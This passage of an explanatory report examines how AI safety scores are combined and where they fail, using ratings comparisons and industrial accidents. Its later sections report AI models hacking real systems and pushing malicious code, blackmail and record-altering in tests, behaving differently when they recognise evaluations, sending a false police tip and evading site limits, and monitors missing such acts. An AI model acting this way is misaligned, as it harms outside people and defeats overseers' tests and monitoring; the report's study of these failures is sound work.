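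The range of 10 points is also too narrow for weight security. Its score comes from 10 simulated thefts, and the defences stopped three of them. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the exercise, those results leave about an 11% chance that the true rate is 50% or higher, so the gate would open in about 11% of draws rather than none. The release would still fail the kind of gate Lonkar proposed, which requires 95% confidence that the control meets its minimum.

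With the geometric mean, weight security accounts for about half of the variation in the result, even though all eight controls count equally and have equal errors. This is because its score is low, and a one-point change affects the geometric mean more when the score is low. A developer who wants a firmer result under this rule should run more theft exercises before retesting the other controls.

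### Treating the rule as one of the choices

To measure how much the choice of rule matters, the assessor can draw the rule at random along with the scores. If the arithmetic mean, geometric mean, harmonic mean and gated average are equally likely, and the scores vary independently as before, the release passes in about 47% of draws.

If Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its variance is 0.47 × 0.53, or about 0.25. Each rule's average Y is its pass rate. The variance of the four pass rates (0.99, 0.70, 0.17 and 0) is about 0.16, so the first-order index for the choice of rule is 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.64.

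The eight scores together have a first-order index of about 0.12. The remaining 0.24 comes from interactions between the scores and the rule, because errors in the scores often change the verdict under the geometric mean, sometimes under the harmonic mean, and almost never under the other two rules. Including these interactions, the rule's total index is about 0.88. Measuring the scores better would leave most of the disagreement in place.

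The 47% depends on which rules the assessor listed and the probability the assessor gave each one, so it is not the probability that the release is safe. If the list left out the harmonic mean and the gate, about 85% of draws would pass. A developer who wanted a favourable figure could fill the list with lenient rules, so whoever writes the list should finalise it before seeing the scores.

The list should also include only rules that someone can defend for this release. Weight security is a prerequisite on the theft route, so there is good reason to reject any rule that lets message filters make up for weak weight security. If the assessor accepts that argument, only the gated average stays on the list and the release fails. Sensitivity analysis can show that the verdict depends on the rule, but the assessor has to choose the rule by examining the routes to harm.

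### Recombining SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates company safety frameworks by averaging four equally weighted dimensions, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by about a point. Between the earlier and latest versions of the study, OpenAI's score for analysis rose from 25% to 28% and its score for governance fell from 39% to 35%. OpenAI's other two scores and all four of Anthropic's stayed the same.

| Rule | Anthropic, both versions | OpenAI, earlier version | OpenAI, latest version |
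|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 34.25 | 33.5 | 33.25 |
| Geometric mean | 32.4 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Lowest dimension | 21 | 25 | 28 |

Anthropic leads only on the arithmetic mean. OpenAI's scores are more even, so it leads on the other two rules in both versions.

The weights can also change the order. If every possible set of four weights is equally likely, Anthropic leads on the latest scores in about 57% of draws with the arithmetic mean and 41% with the geometric mean, or about half across both rules. If the weights stay very close to equal, the order depends only on the rule, with Anthropic always first under one and OpenAI always first under the other.

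Most of the ranking is steadier than the top two places. Using the geometric mean swaps the top two companies, moves Amazon above Microsoft and NVIDIA above xAI, and leaves every other company in place. Under the weakest-link rule, xAI falls from eighth to joint last because it scores 5% for risk treatment. Readers can be confident that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of the other ten companies, but not about which of the two is first.

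The scores also move by more than a point between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) sheet lists SaferAI's scores from July 2025, when Meta led the five companies listed with 33% and xAI had 5%. In the latest edition, Meta has 23% and xAI has 22%. Governance scores moved less. The institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) sheet lists Anthropic at 48% and xAI at 23%, compared with 49% and 16% now.

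Some of these changes may reflect new frameworks, such as the one xAI published in August 2025, and others may reflect stricter criteria. Either way, a one-point lead is small compared with these changes.

### Raters who judge the same companies

An assessor can vary only the choices they think of, but comparing independent raters' judgments of the same companies can reveal differences that nobody thought to include.

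The largest body of evidence comes from corporate sustainability. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. To find out why the ratings differed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, estimated each agency's weights, and split the disagreement into three parts.

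| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The agencies judge the same attribute with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | The agencies cover different attributes | 38% |
| Weights | The agencies differ on how much each attribute matters | 6% |

The weights explained very little here, although people often argue about them when they argue about an index. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect": an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. Such errors don't cancel out in an average, and neither do those of the generous assessor in the invented release.

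Hospital ratings can disagree even more. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity* (Austin et al., 2015) compared four national rating systems in the United States. No hospital was a high performer in all four. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated as high performers, only 10% were high performers in another. The systems had different aims, and one that focuses on avoiding medical errors may pick different hospitals from one that looks for the best care in difficult cases.

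### Meta and Google DeepMind

AI safety raters rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, but AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, latest version | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | About 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall, December 2025 | 2.08 | 1.10 |
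| Future of Life Institute, overall, July 2026 | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only, December 2025 | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only, July 2026 | C | C− |

The results differ partly because SaferAI rates only written frameworks, while the other two also consider things like safety research. In July the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind ahead in all six domains, but by only a third of a grade point on safety frameworks, compared with 1.4 points on information sharing.

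The verdict also depends on how controls are measured. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own reviewers did the scoring. They still put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. SaferAI gives lower scores to commitments with words such as "may", which it found more often in Google DeepMind's framework, and it gave Meta credit for describing in detail how harm could occur. The institute's reviewers could decide for themselves how much weight to give wording and detail.

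The ratings are harder to compare because both companies updated their frameworks in April 2026, in time for the institute's July grades but after SaferAI had finished its assessment. In December, the Future of Life Institute graded the two companies a full grade point apart on frameworks, so the later near-agreement may partly reflect Meta's new document. Two companies and three raters are too few to divide the disagreement into reliable percentages, the way Berg and colleagues did.

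Meta's lead in SaferAI's own ratings is weak. Meta stays ahead when companies are compared by geometric mean or by their lowest dimension, but with an arithmetic mean it leads in only about 67% of random draws of the weights. Which company is judged safer depends on whether the comparison covers written promises or a broader record.

The raters agree more about how well the two companies score than about which is ahead. SaferAI gives both about a fifth of the available marks, and the institute gives neither more than a C overall. That agreement could matter more for a decision with a pass mark, because the order makes no difference to the verdict if every credible rater puts a system below the minimum.

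### What to publish with a score

A small change in score near a grade threshold can look like a change in safety. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's overall score from the Future of Life Institute fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and its published grade dropped from C+ to C. In the same period, the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. If four reviewers graded a domain, raising one reviewer's grade from C to C+ would add about 0.01 to the overall score. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI at C+.

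Anyone who publishes a score should give a range with it. The invented release would score 75, with 90% of draws between about 72 and 78 if the errors are independent. The publisher should also state the assumptions behind the range, because errors shared across the scores would make it much wider.

The publisher should also report how often the verdict changes. The invented release passes on its average, but about 53% of draws fail when the rule varies among the four options. This figure is more useful than the range, which lies entirely above the pass mark and would reassure a reader who didn't know another rule gives the opposite answer.

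Finally, the publisher should name the choice that matters most and explain why the assessor made it. Here that choice is the rule, which has a first-order index of 0.64, so a reader should look first at the reason for allowing or forbidding other controls to make up for poor weight security.

Publishing the separate scores and weights would let readers run these tests themselves. SaferAI publishes both, so outsiders can recombine its ratings. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, but it could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone. Readers could then tell whether a C meant that the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

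## When a good score goes with high risk

Varying the scores, weights and rules shows how much a verdict depends on them, but every variation starts from the same measurements. If those measurements miss the danger, the verdict can be stable and still wrong. The assessor may have scored documents instead of performance, or left out the way harm would occur. The scores may have stayed the same while the model grew more capable, or developers may have learned to target them. The model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

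### Two years of green ratings

In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the water. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

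The corrosion went unnoticed for at least four years, and the plant's official ratings were good for the last two. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's auditor, describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated plants by colour, from green for acceptable performance to red for the most serious problems. The commission based the ratings on its own inspections and on figures that the operators reported. Davis-Besse received only green ratings from April 2000, when the system began, until workers found the cavity.

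The commission already knew about several warning signs.

| Sign | Earlier level | Later level | How people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained coolant leakage | At most about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998 | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons after a repair in 1999 | Well below the limit of 1 gallon |
| Acid on the air coolers | Seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings from late 1998 to May 2001 | Routine maintenance |
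| Filters on radiation monitors | New filters every month | Clogged hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002 | A distraction for staff |

Unexplained leakage never exceeded the limit. But after FirstEnergy, the operator, repaired the valve it blamed, the leak rate was still roughly two and a half to four times its old level. Comparing the rate with the plant's own past would have been more informative than comparing it with the limit. FirstEnergy later acknowledged, in a statement quoted by NEI Magazine, that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

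The good rating also made the problem harder to find. The commission gave much less attention to plants it considered good performers, and its new system kept minor issues out of inspection reports. Because the leakage was under the limit, inspectors stopped mentioning it. A developer that tested its best-scoring controls less often would run the same risk. It could guard against this by picking some of those controls at random for a full inspection, and by plotting every measurement alongside its past values.

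### Documents and performance

According to FirstEnergy's records, staff cleaned the vessel lid during the 2000 shutdown, but they had not finished the job. An assessor who scored the records would have given credit for unfinished work.

A whole safety case can have this fault. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and others had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005, so the fleet would have met a checklist requirement to have one. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had presented its part as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had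 assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

AI developers can also have a control that doesn't operate everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological safeguards did not cover a very large number of contractor chats. A laboratory test could have measured the filters' block rate accurately, but that rate would not have applied to these chats.

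An assessor can find such a gap by asking what share of real traffic passed through each control and checking the answer against a sample of logs. In the invented release, the filters block 85% of dangerous requests in testing. If 10% of traffic bypassed them, they would block only 76.5% of all dangerous requests, even though the test result was correct.

### Routes that nobody scored

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180 other people. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the refinery's 2004 injury rate was the lowest in its history, about a third of the average for American refineries.

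An injury rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls. At Texas City, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. Protection against falls does nothing to prevent that kind of accident. The injury rate also counts a death the same as a lesser injury, and three workers had died at the site in 2004.

Some AI indexes list what they leave out. Artificial Analysis designed its December 2026 index to score refusals, and it lists malicious tool calls and model theft as subjects for future versions. A tool call is a model's use of other software, for example to run code or submit a form. Agents make tool calls, so a reader choosing a model to act as an agent would need evidence beyond this index.

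Harm can also happen before a release. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. They also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

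The analysis of the invented release covers misuse by customers and theft of the weights, but not harm during the developer's own tests. All eight controls could therefore score 100 while this danger remained.

The assessor can look for routes the index doesn't cover by taking each known incident, at any company, and asking which score would have been lower beforehand if it had happened here. If no score would have been lower, the index doesn't cover that route. This method finds only routes that have already led to an incident, so the assessor also needs people to look for new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for new routes.

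### Scores and growing capability

The yearly misuse risk in the invented release could double while every score stayed the same. That risk was about 0.5%, based on a 10% chance of a serious attempt. If a more capable model attracted or enabled twice as many serious attackers and that chance rose to 20%, the risk would rise to about 1% with the same controls.

Anthropic made its biology safeguards stricter for Fable 5 in response to a change of this kind. In a report that the American radio station WDBO quoted, the company said its earlier safeguards mainly stopped novices from recreating known biological weapons, whereas today's models can help with complex research. An old score for those narrower safeguards might still accurately measure how well they stop novices.

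A safety score can also rise merely because a model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found a close association for around half of the benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed set of attacks. The association was much weaker for tests of bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. Scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weaponisation risk tended to get worse as capability rose.

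When an assessor averages benchmark scores, a new model's average can stay level even though the model is riskier to release than the previous one. For example, it might score better on truthfulness but worse on weaponisation.

Later work has broadened the doubts about what benchmarks measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Many also didn't clearly define what they were supposed to measure. In its September 2026 analysis, Anthropic said that building alignment tests that represent how a system behaves in use is an open research problem.

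An assessor can check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures capability by plotting safety scores against capability scores. Artificial Analysis publishes such charts for its own index. If most of the difference between two models' safety scores disappears after adjusting for capability, the benchmark adds little information about safety. The opposite problem is a score that stays the same while the model becomes more capable. The remedy is for each score to expire when the model becomes significantly more capable, so that the developer has to test the control again.

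### Scores that become targets

When a score affects a company's reputation or its permission to release, the company has a reason to improve the score in the easiest way. Even when the company acts honestly, engineers naturally work on the failures that tests reveal, so those failures become rarer than similar ones that nobody tested.

Anthropic's alignment blog gives a possible example. In earlier experiments, some leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage in fictional situations. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But in new scenarios, models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human go-between. The progress may be real and may extend beyond blackmail, but the original tests can no longer show how far it extends.

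Anthropic faces the same difficulty with its hacking incidents. It has added tests that imitate those incidents to its pre-release checks, so a pass by a future model will be weaker evidence than a pass by a model tested before anyone knew about the problem.

The usual safeguard is to keep some tests secret, or to have new ones written by people who haven't seen the old ones. Suppose the developer of the invented release trained its filters on the published test requests, and their score rose from 85 to 97. If the filters then scored 86 on new, equally difficult requests, only one point of the 12-point gain would reflect better protection.

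Written commitments can become targets too. A rating based on documents rewards companies for promising more. California's law gives them a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million under that law for violating its own framework. A company could respond to both incentives by covering every subject in language too vague to violate. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, though the companies may just want flexibility.

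A developer can also change the threshold a model must stay below. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new definition. The new wording may be a better guide to catastrophic risk, but readers can tell how much of the verdict comes from the wording only if the developer reports the result under both definitions.

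### Models that recognise tests

A test predicts behaviour in use only if the model would act the same way in both. Suppose a model fails in a share f of real cases, but recognises a share q of its tests and always behaves well in those. The measured failure rate is then

(1 − q) × f.

If the true failure rate is 10%, but the model recognises 80% of the tests and passes all of those, testers will measure a failure rate of 2%. The control would score 98 instead of 90, and more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise.

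Developers have known about this for some time. In 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios. In a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained that the model often said it was being tested. The company suspected that the model also recognised tests without mentioning them.

The 2026 incidents involved a more awkward version of the problem because the models acted badly while describing the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted that explanation. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and it regretted making strong claims about their beliefs based on their own statements. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but otherwise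 behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate could be too high for real systems if they would behave better there. It could also be about right if they would wrongly conclude that a real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

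Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved the models or they had noticed that they were being evaluated.

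Testers can partly answer this question by changing only the cues that make a test look real. If the failure rate changes a lot, a single score is misleading, and they should publish the rate for each version. They can also compare test results with transcripts of ordinary use. Neither method works well for a disaster that never occurs in ordinary use and that nobody can simulate convincingly.

### The top grade and the October report

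In July 2026 Anthropic received the top grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, a C+. Three months later, on 9 October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It described four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
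- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool

Anthropic found that these cases had minimal impact and considered them much less severe than the hacking incidents. In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description and left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern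 (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The case can't establish that the index failed, because the index rates companies and doesn't predict what a model will do on a given website. To know whether the ranking was wrong, we would need to know how often the other eight companies' models did similar things, and nobody has searched all their records in the same way.

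Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison. Anthropic found these cases because it looked for them, and it published them. OpenAI, which came second in the index, also disclosed serious incidents in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. An index that rewards openness tends to give high grades to companies with many known incidents. A company with a failing grade and no reported incidents may have been careful or lucky, or it may be unaware of incidents that did happen.

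The case does rule out reading the top grade as evidence that a company's models stay within their limits. It also shows that graders cannot count incidents the company has not yet found or made public. Anthropic disclosed three of the hacking incidents on 30 July, after the index had appeared, and discovered the fourth, which dated from January 2026, only in August.

In a fairer test of the index, one outside group would have the same access to several companies. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its transcripts and interview staff about the hacking incidents. Similar investigations at companies with different grades would show whether higher-graded companies have fewer incidents per million transcripts.

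### Evidence from cars and restaurants

Some safety scores do predict harm. Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared Euro NCAP's crash-test ratings with real collisions in Sweden. Cars with three or four stars had about a 30% lower risk of severe or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating. The test physically resembles the accidents it is meant to predict, and there are enough collisions to check its predictions.

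The evidence on restaurant inspections is more mixed. Irwin and colleagues (1989) compared 28 restaurants in the Seattle area that had caused outbreaks of illness with 56 that had not. Restaurants with poor inspection scores were about five times as likely to have had an outbreak. But Jones and colleagues (2004) examined more than 167,000 inspections in Tennessee and found no difference in average scores between restaurants with outbreaks and those without. Cruz and colleagues (2001) likewise found no overall difference in Miami-Dade County.

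Individual violations were sometimes more strongly associated with outbreaks than the total score was. In Seattle, restaurants that failed to keep risky food at the right temperature were about ten times as likely to have an outbreak, twice the figure for restaurants with a poor overall score. In Miami, signs of vermin were the only violation that distinguished restaurants with outbreaks from those without. Bad temperature control can directly cause food poisoning, whereas the total also includes points for things that rarely make anyone ill. This is another reason to publish separate scores for AI controls, especially for any control that is the only one blocking a route to harm.

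A score might also reduce harm by encouraging improvement, whether or not it predicts well. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined this with better data and did not find the effect. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grading began, so illness fell afterwards in neighbouring counties too.

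No published study appears to have shown that an AI safety score predicts accidents. Car ratings are an encouraging precedent for tests that closely imitate how harm happens, but much less so for ratings of written policies.

### Rare disasters and near misses

Catastrophes are too rare to provide a direct test. The invented release has a yearly risk of 2.5%, so it has about a 78% chance of going ten years without harm, compared with 95% for a release with a yearly risk of 0.5%. Ten years without harm is only about 1.2 times as likely for the safer release, so it would be very weak evidence that a release is the safer one.

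Comparing groups doesn't help much. Suppose releases with high scores have a 1% yearly risk and those with low scores have 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 760

years of experience in each group. With six releases in each group, that would take more than a century, and the models would change many times in the meantime.

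Near misses are more common than disasters. If they were 100 times as common in each group, at one a year in one group and three a year in the other, about eight release-years per group would be enough. This calculation assumes that near misses and disasters rise and fall together, which is plausible only when the same chain of events can lead to both. At Texas City, minor injuries were common but were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Flammable material had also escaped from the stack involved in the disaster in eight serious earlier incidents, and the Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not investigated them properly.

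There were also precedents for the damage at Davis-Besse. Two other plants had found significant corrosion on their reactor vessels in 1987, and a later industry study concluded that boric acid could corrode up to four inches of steel a year. According to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force judged the damage at Davis-Besse preventable, partly because the regulator, the owner and the industry had failed to follow up on such experience.

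AI developers have begun to collect comparable data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated searches of transcripts from recent internal tests. The searches found that models had exploited flaws in the test environments without compromising any outside system. These exploits are near misses on the same causal path as the hacking incidents, and a developer could track how many occur per million transcripts.

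The incident count depends heavily on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three hacking incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the company found no other incidents as severe. These limits carry over to public databases. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, dates the events from April to July and so leaves out the one in January.

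A count of near misses can also make the risk look lower than it is, because it includes only the attempts that the safeguards detected. In the invented release, about 5.5% of dangerous attempts get past both refusal training and the filters. Monitoring stops only about 0.4% of all attempts, and the remaining 5.1% succeed. For every near miss in the developer's records, more than 11 attempts would have succeeded undetected. Anthropic found a real example when it tested new monitors on the old transcripts. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated.

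A developer therefore needs a second way of finding failures that doesn't rely on the same signals, such as reports from outsiders or manual review of a random sample. It can also plant known failures in its logs and measure what share the staff find. That share is a better basis for a score than the number of near misses reported, because a developer that lost points for each one could improve its score by looking for them less.

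## Turning the result into a release decision

The assessor of the invented release now has eight scores, an average of 75 and an estimated yearly risk of about 2.5%. The developer still has to decide what to do with the model. People who want to launch will tend to read the results favourably, so it is best to write most of the decision procedure before anyone has seen them.

### Setting the limits first

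In established risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept, and later judges its findings against those criteria. Lonkar likewise holds that an organisation must set its weights, tolerances and acceptance limits before it examines any test results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A developer who adopted that goal would need a second defence on the theft route, where weight security is the only one.

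The developer should base each gate on how much risk it will accept. Suppose it accepts a yearly risk of at most 1% on each route to harm and 2% in total (both figures are invented). Theft contributes 2% because 70% of the simulated thefts succeed. Reducing that to 1% means letting no more than 35% succeed, so weight security has to score at least 65. The gate of 50 in the earlier sections was only a round number, and a release that just met it would have a theft risk of about 1.4%.

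The pass mark of 70 for the average is even less justified, because systems with very different amounts of risk can have the same average. An assessor can use the average to follow progress, but shouldn't base the release decision on it.

The developer should also say in advance how many rounds of testing count. Suppose an inadequate control has a 5% chance of passing its gate in one round. If the developer repeats the test up to five times and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Retesting after a repair is reasonable if the developer records every round and what changed between rounds.

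Giving an outside reviewer a dated copy of the limits would let others check that nobody changed them afterwards. The public had no way to check this for OpenAI's Astra decision.

### Comparing each route with the tolerance

The risk estimate for each route should allow for the chance that the analysis is wrong. In the scoring section, 99% confidence in the analysis gave a misuse risk of 0.6%, which is within the 1% limit. At 90% confidence, the risk would be 1.5%, and the release would fail on misuse as well as theft. Confidence would need to be at least about 95% to keep misuse within the limit.

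Few AI developers have published a numerical risk tolerance, but other industries offer reference points. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeded one in 5,000 (0.02%) a year.

If an attack in the invented example killed that many people, the misuse risk alone would be 30 times too high. The example's limits are large to keep the arithmetic readable. A real developer would find it very hard to defend a 1% yearly chance of mass deaths.

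### Four possible decisions

The developer can release the model fully, restrict the release, delay it or refuse it. The next table assumes that confidence in the misuse estimate is 99%, that vetting customers cuts the yearly chance of a serious misuse attempt from 10% to 1%, and that moving the weights to isolated storage cuts the theft risk by 90%.

| Decision | Misuse | Theft | Total | Within the limits? |
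|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% | No |
| Release to vetted customers only | 0.06% | 2.0% | 2.1% | No |
| Delay, leaving the weights where they are | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | No |
| Delay, moving the weights to isolated storage | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Yes |
| Refusal, deleting the weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes |

A restricted release is suitable when the danger depends on who has access. Here it would reduce the misuse risk, which was already acceptable, but not the risk of theft. Delaying the release would help only if the developer also moved the weights, because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

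A developer that delays a release should name the repair it is waiting for and the test the model must pass before release. Otherwise, commercial pressure may end the delay too early. Refusing to release the model makes sense when nobody can identify a feasible repair. Refusal gives up whatever good the model would have done, so the developer should record that loss too.

### The nuclear regulator's Action Matrix

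A developer can also decide in advance how to respond to each kind of result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 2000 with its Action Matrix, a table that links its colour ratings (green, white, yellow and red) to fixed responses. The thresholds have changed over the years, and this description is simplified.

| Column | Results that put a plant there | Response |
|---|---|---|
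| 1 | All green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two white | An extra inspection of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow, or several white in related areas | A broader inspection |
| 4 | One red, several yellow, or a long-lasting column 3 problem | An extensive inspection across the plant, and possibly formal orders |
| 5 | Performance the commission judges unacceptable | The plant may not operate |

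The commission puts a plant in column 4 for a single red result, however many of its other results are green. It can also respond more strongly when a plant has several moderate problems, which a simple gate would not allow for. An AI developer could copy this by requiring another round of independent tests whenever two or more controls pass their gates by only a few points.

The matrix depends on inspectors finding the problems, and at Davis-Besse they didn't. It is also designed for plants that are already running, where the usual response to a moderate problem is more inspection, whereas a developer that hasn't yet released an AI system can wait.

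### Judging a system by its least mature technology

Engineers use technology readiness levels to describe how far a technology has developed, from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the technology has worked in actual use). The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) tells assessors to begin by identifying the critical technologies, the ones that the system needs and that are new or used in a new way. They then rate each one separately. The least mature critical technology limits the readiness of the whole system.

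This is a weakest-link rule, but it avoids some of the problems described in the earlier section on combining scores. The assessor first removes everything that isn't critical, so a minor component can't determine the result. In the invented release, the assessor would keep weight security on the list and remove a weak extra filter behind three other safeguards.

The levels don't show whether the technologies work together. In 2006 Sauser and colleagues proposed a system readiness level to fill that gap. It adds a second nine-level scale for how well each pair of technologies is integrated. If Tⱼ is the readiness of technology j and Iᵢⱼ is its integration with technology i, both divided by 9, the score for technology i is

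average of Iᵢⱼ × Tⱼ over the technologies connected to i, including i itself.

The system's score is the average of these results. A system of two perfectly integrated technologies scores 0.67 whether one is at level 9 and the other at level 3 or both are at level 6. Averaging therefore lets a mature technology compensate for an immature one, which the least-mature rule prevents.

In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) objected to doing this arithmetic on ordinal scales. Numbering the levels from 0 instead of 1 can change which product is larger, as with the letter grades in the scoring section. Integration matters, but an assessor can learn more about it by testing the controls together than from this calculation.

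### Six waivers before Challenger

Before each space shuttle launch, NASA held a flight readiness review in which contractors and managers at successive levels certified that their parts were ready or reported any remaining problems. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber O-rings failed to seal in the cold.

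The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that NASA had known about the problem with the joint for years. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The programme's rules required a backup for such parts, so in March 1983 managers waived the requirement.

In July 1985, after O-ring damage on an earlier flight, the booster managers imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The booster project manager then waived it for every flight, six times in a row before Challenger's last launch. The senior officials who approved that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

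Each safe return made the next waiver look more reasonable, but it was weak evidence of safety. Even if every flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of six safe flights in a row would have been 53% (0.9⁶).

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and gradually came to see the damage as acceptable. If she is right, the waivers needed an end date, and the people making the final decision needed to see them, since another signature on the form would not have been enough.

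### Who may override a gate

The main argument for discretion is that a rigid gate can block the safer option. Suppose the developer's older model is already in public use with a yearly risk of 4%, and the new release, at 2.6%, would replace it. If the gate blocks the new release, the higher risk continues. But the developer could also withdraw the older model, an option that people arguing for an exception may leave out.

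A harder case would arise if a new model could help stop a wave of attacks on hospitals, but repairing its weight security would take three months. Nobody writing the rules can foresee every such case.

The argument against discretion is that the people who can grant an exception usually want to launch. They can nearly always find a reason to grant one, such as a competitor's plans or the benefits to users. Staff who expect an exception also have less incentive to fix the control.

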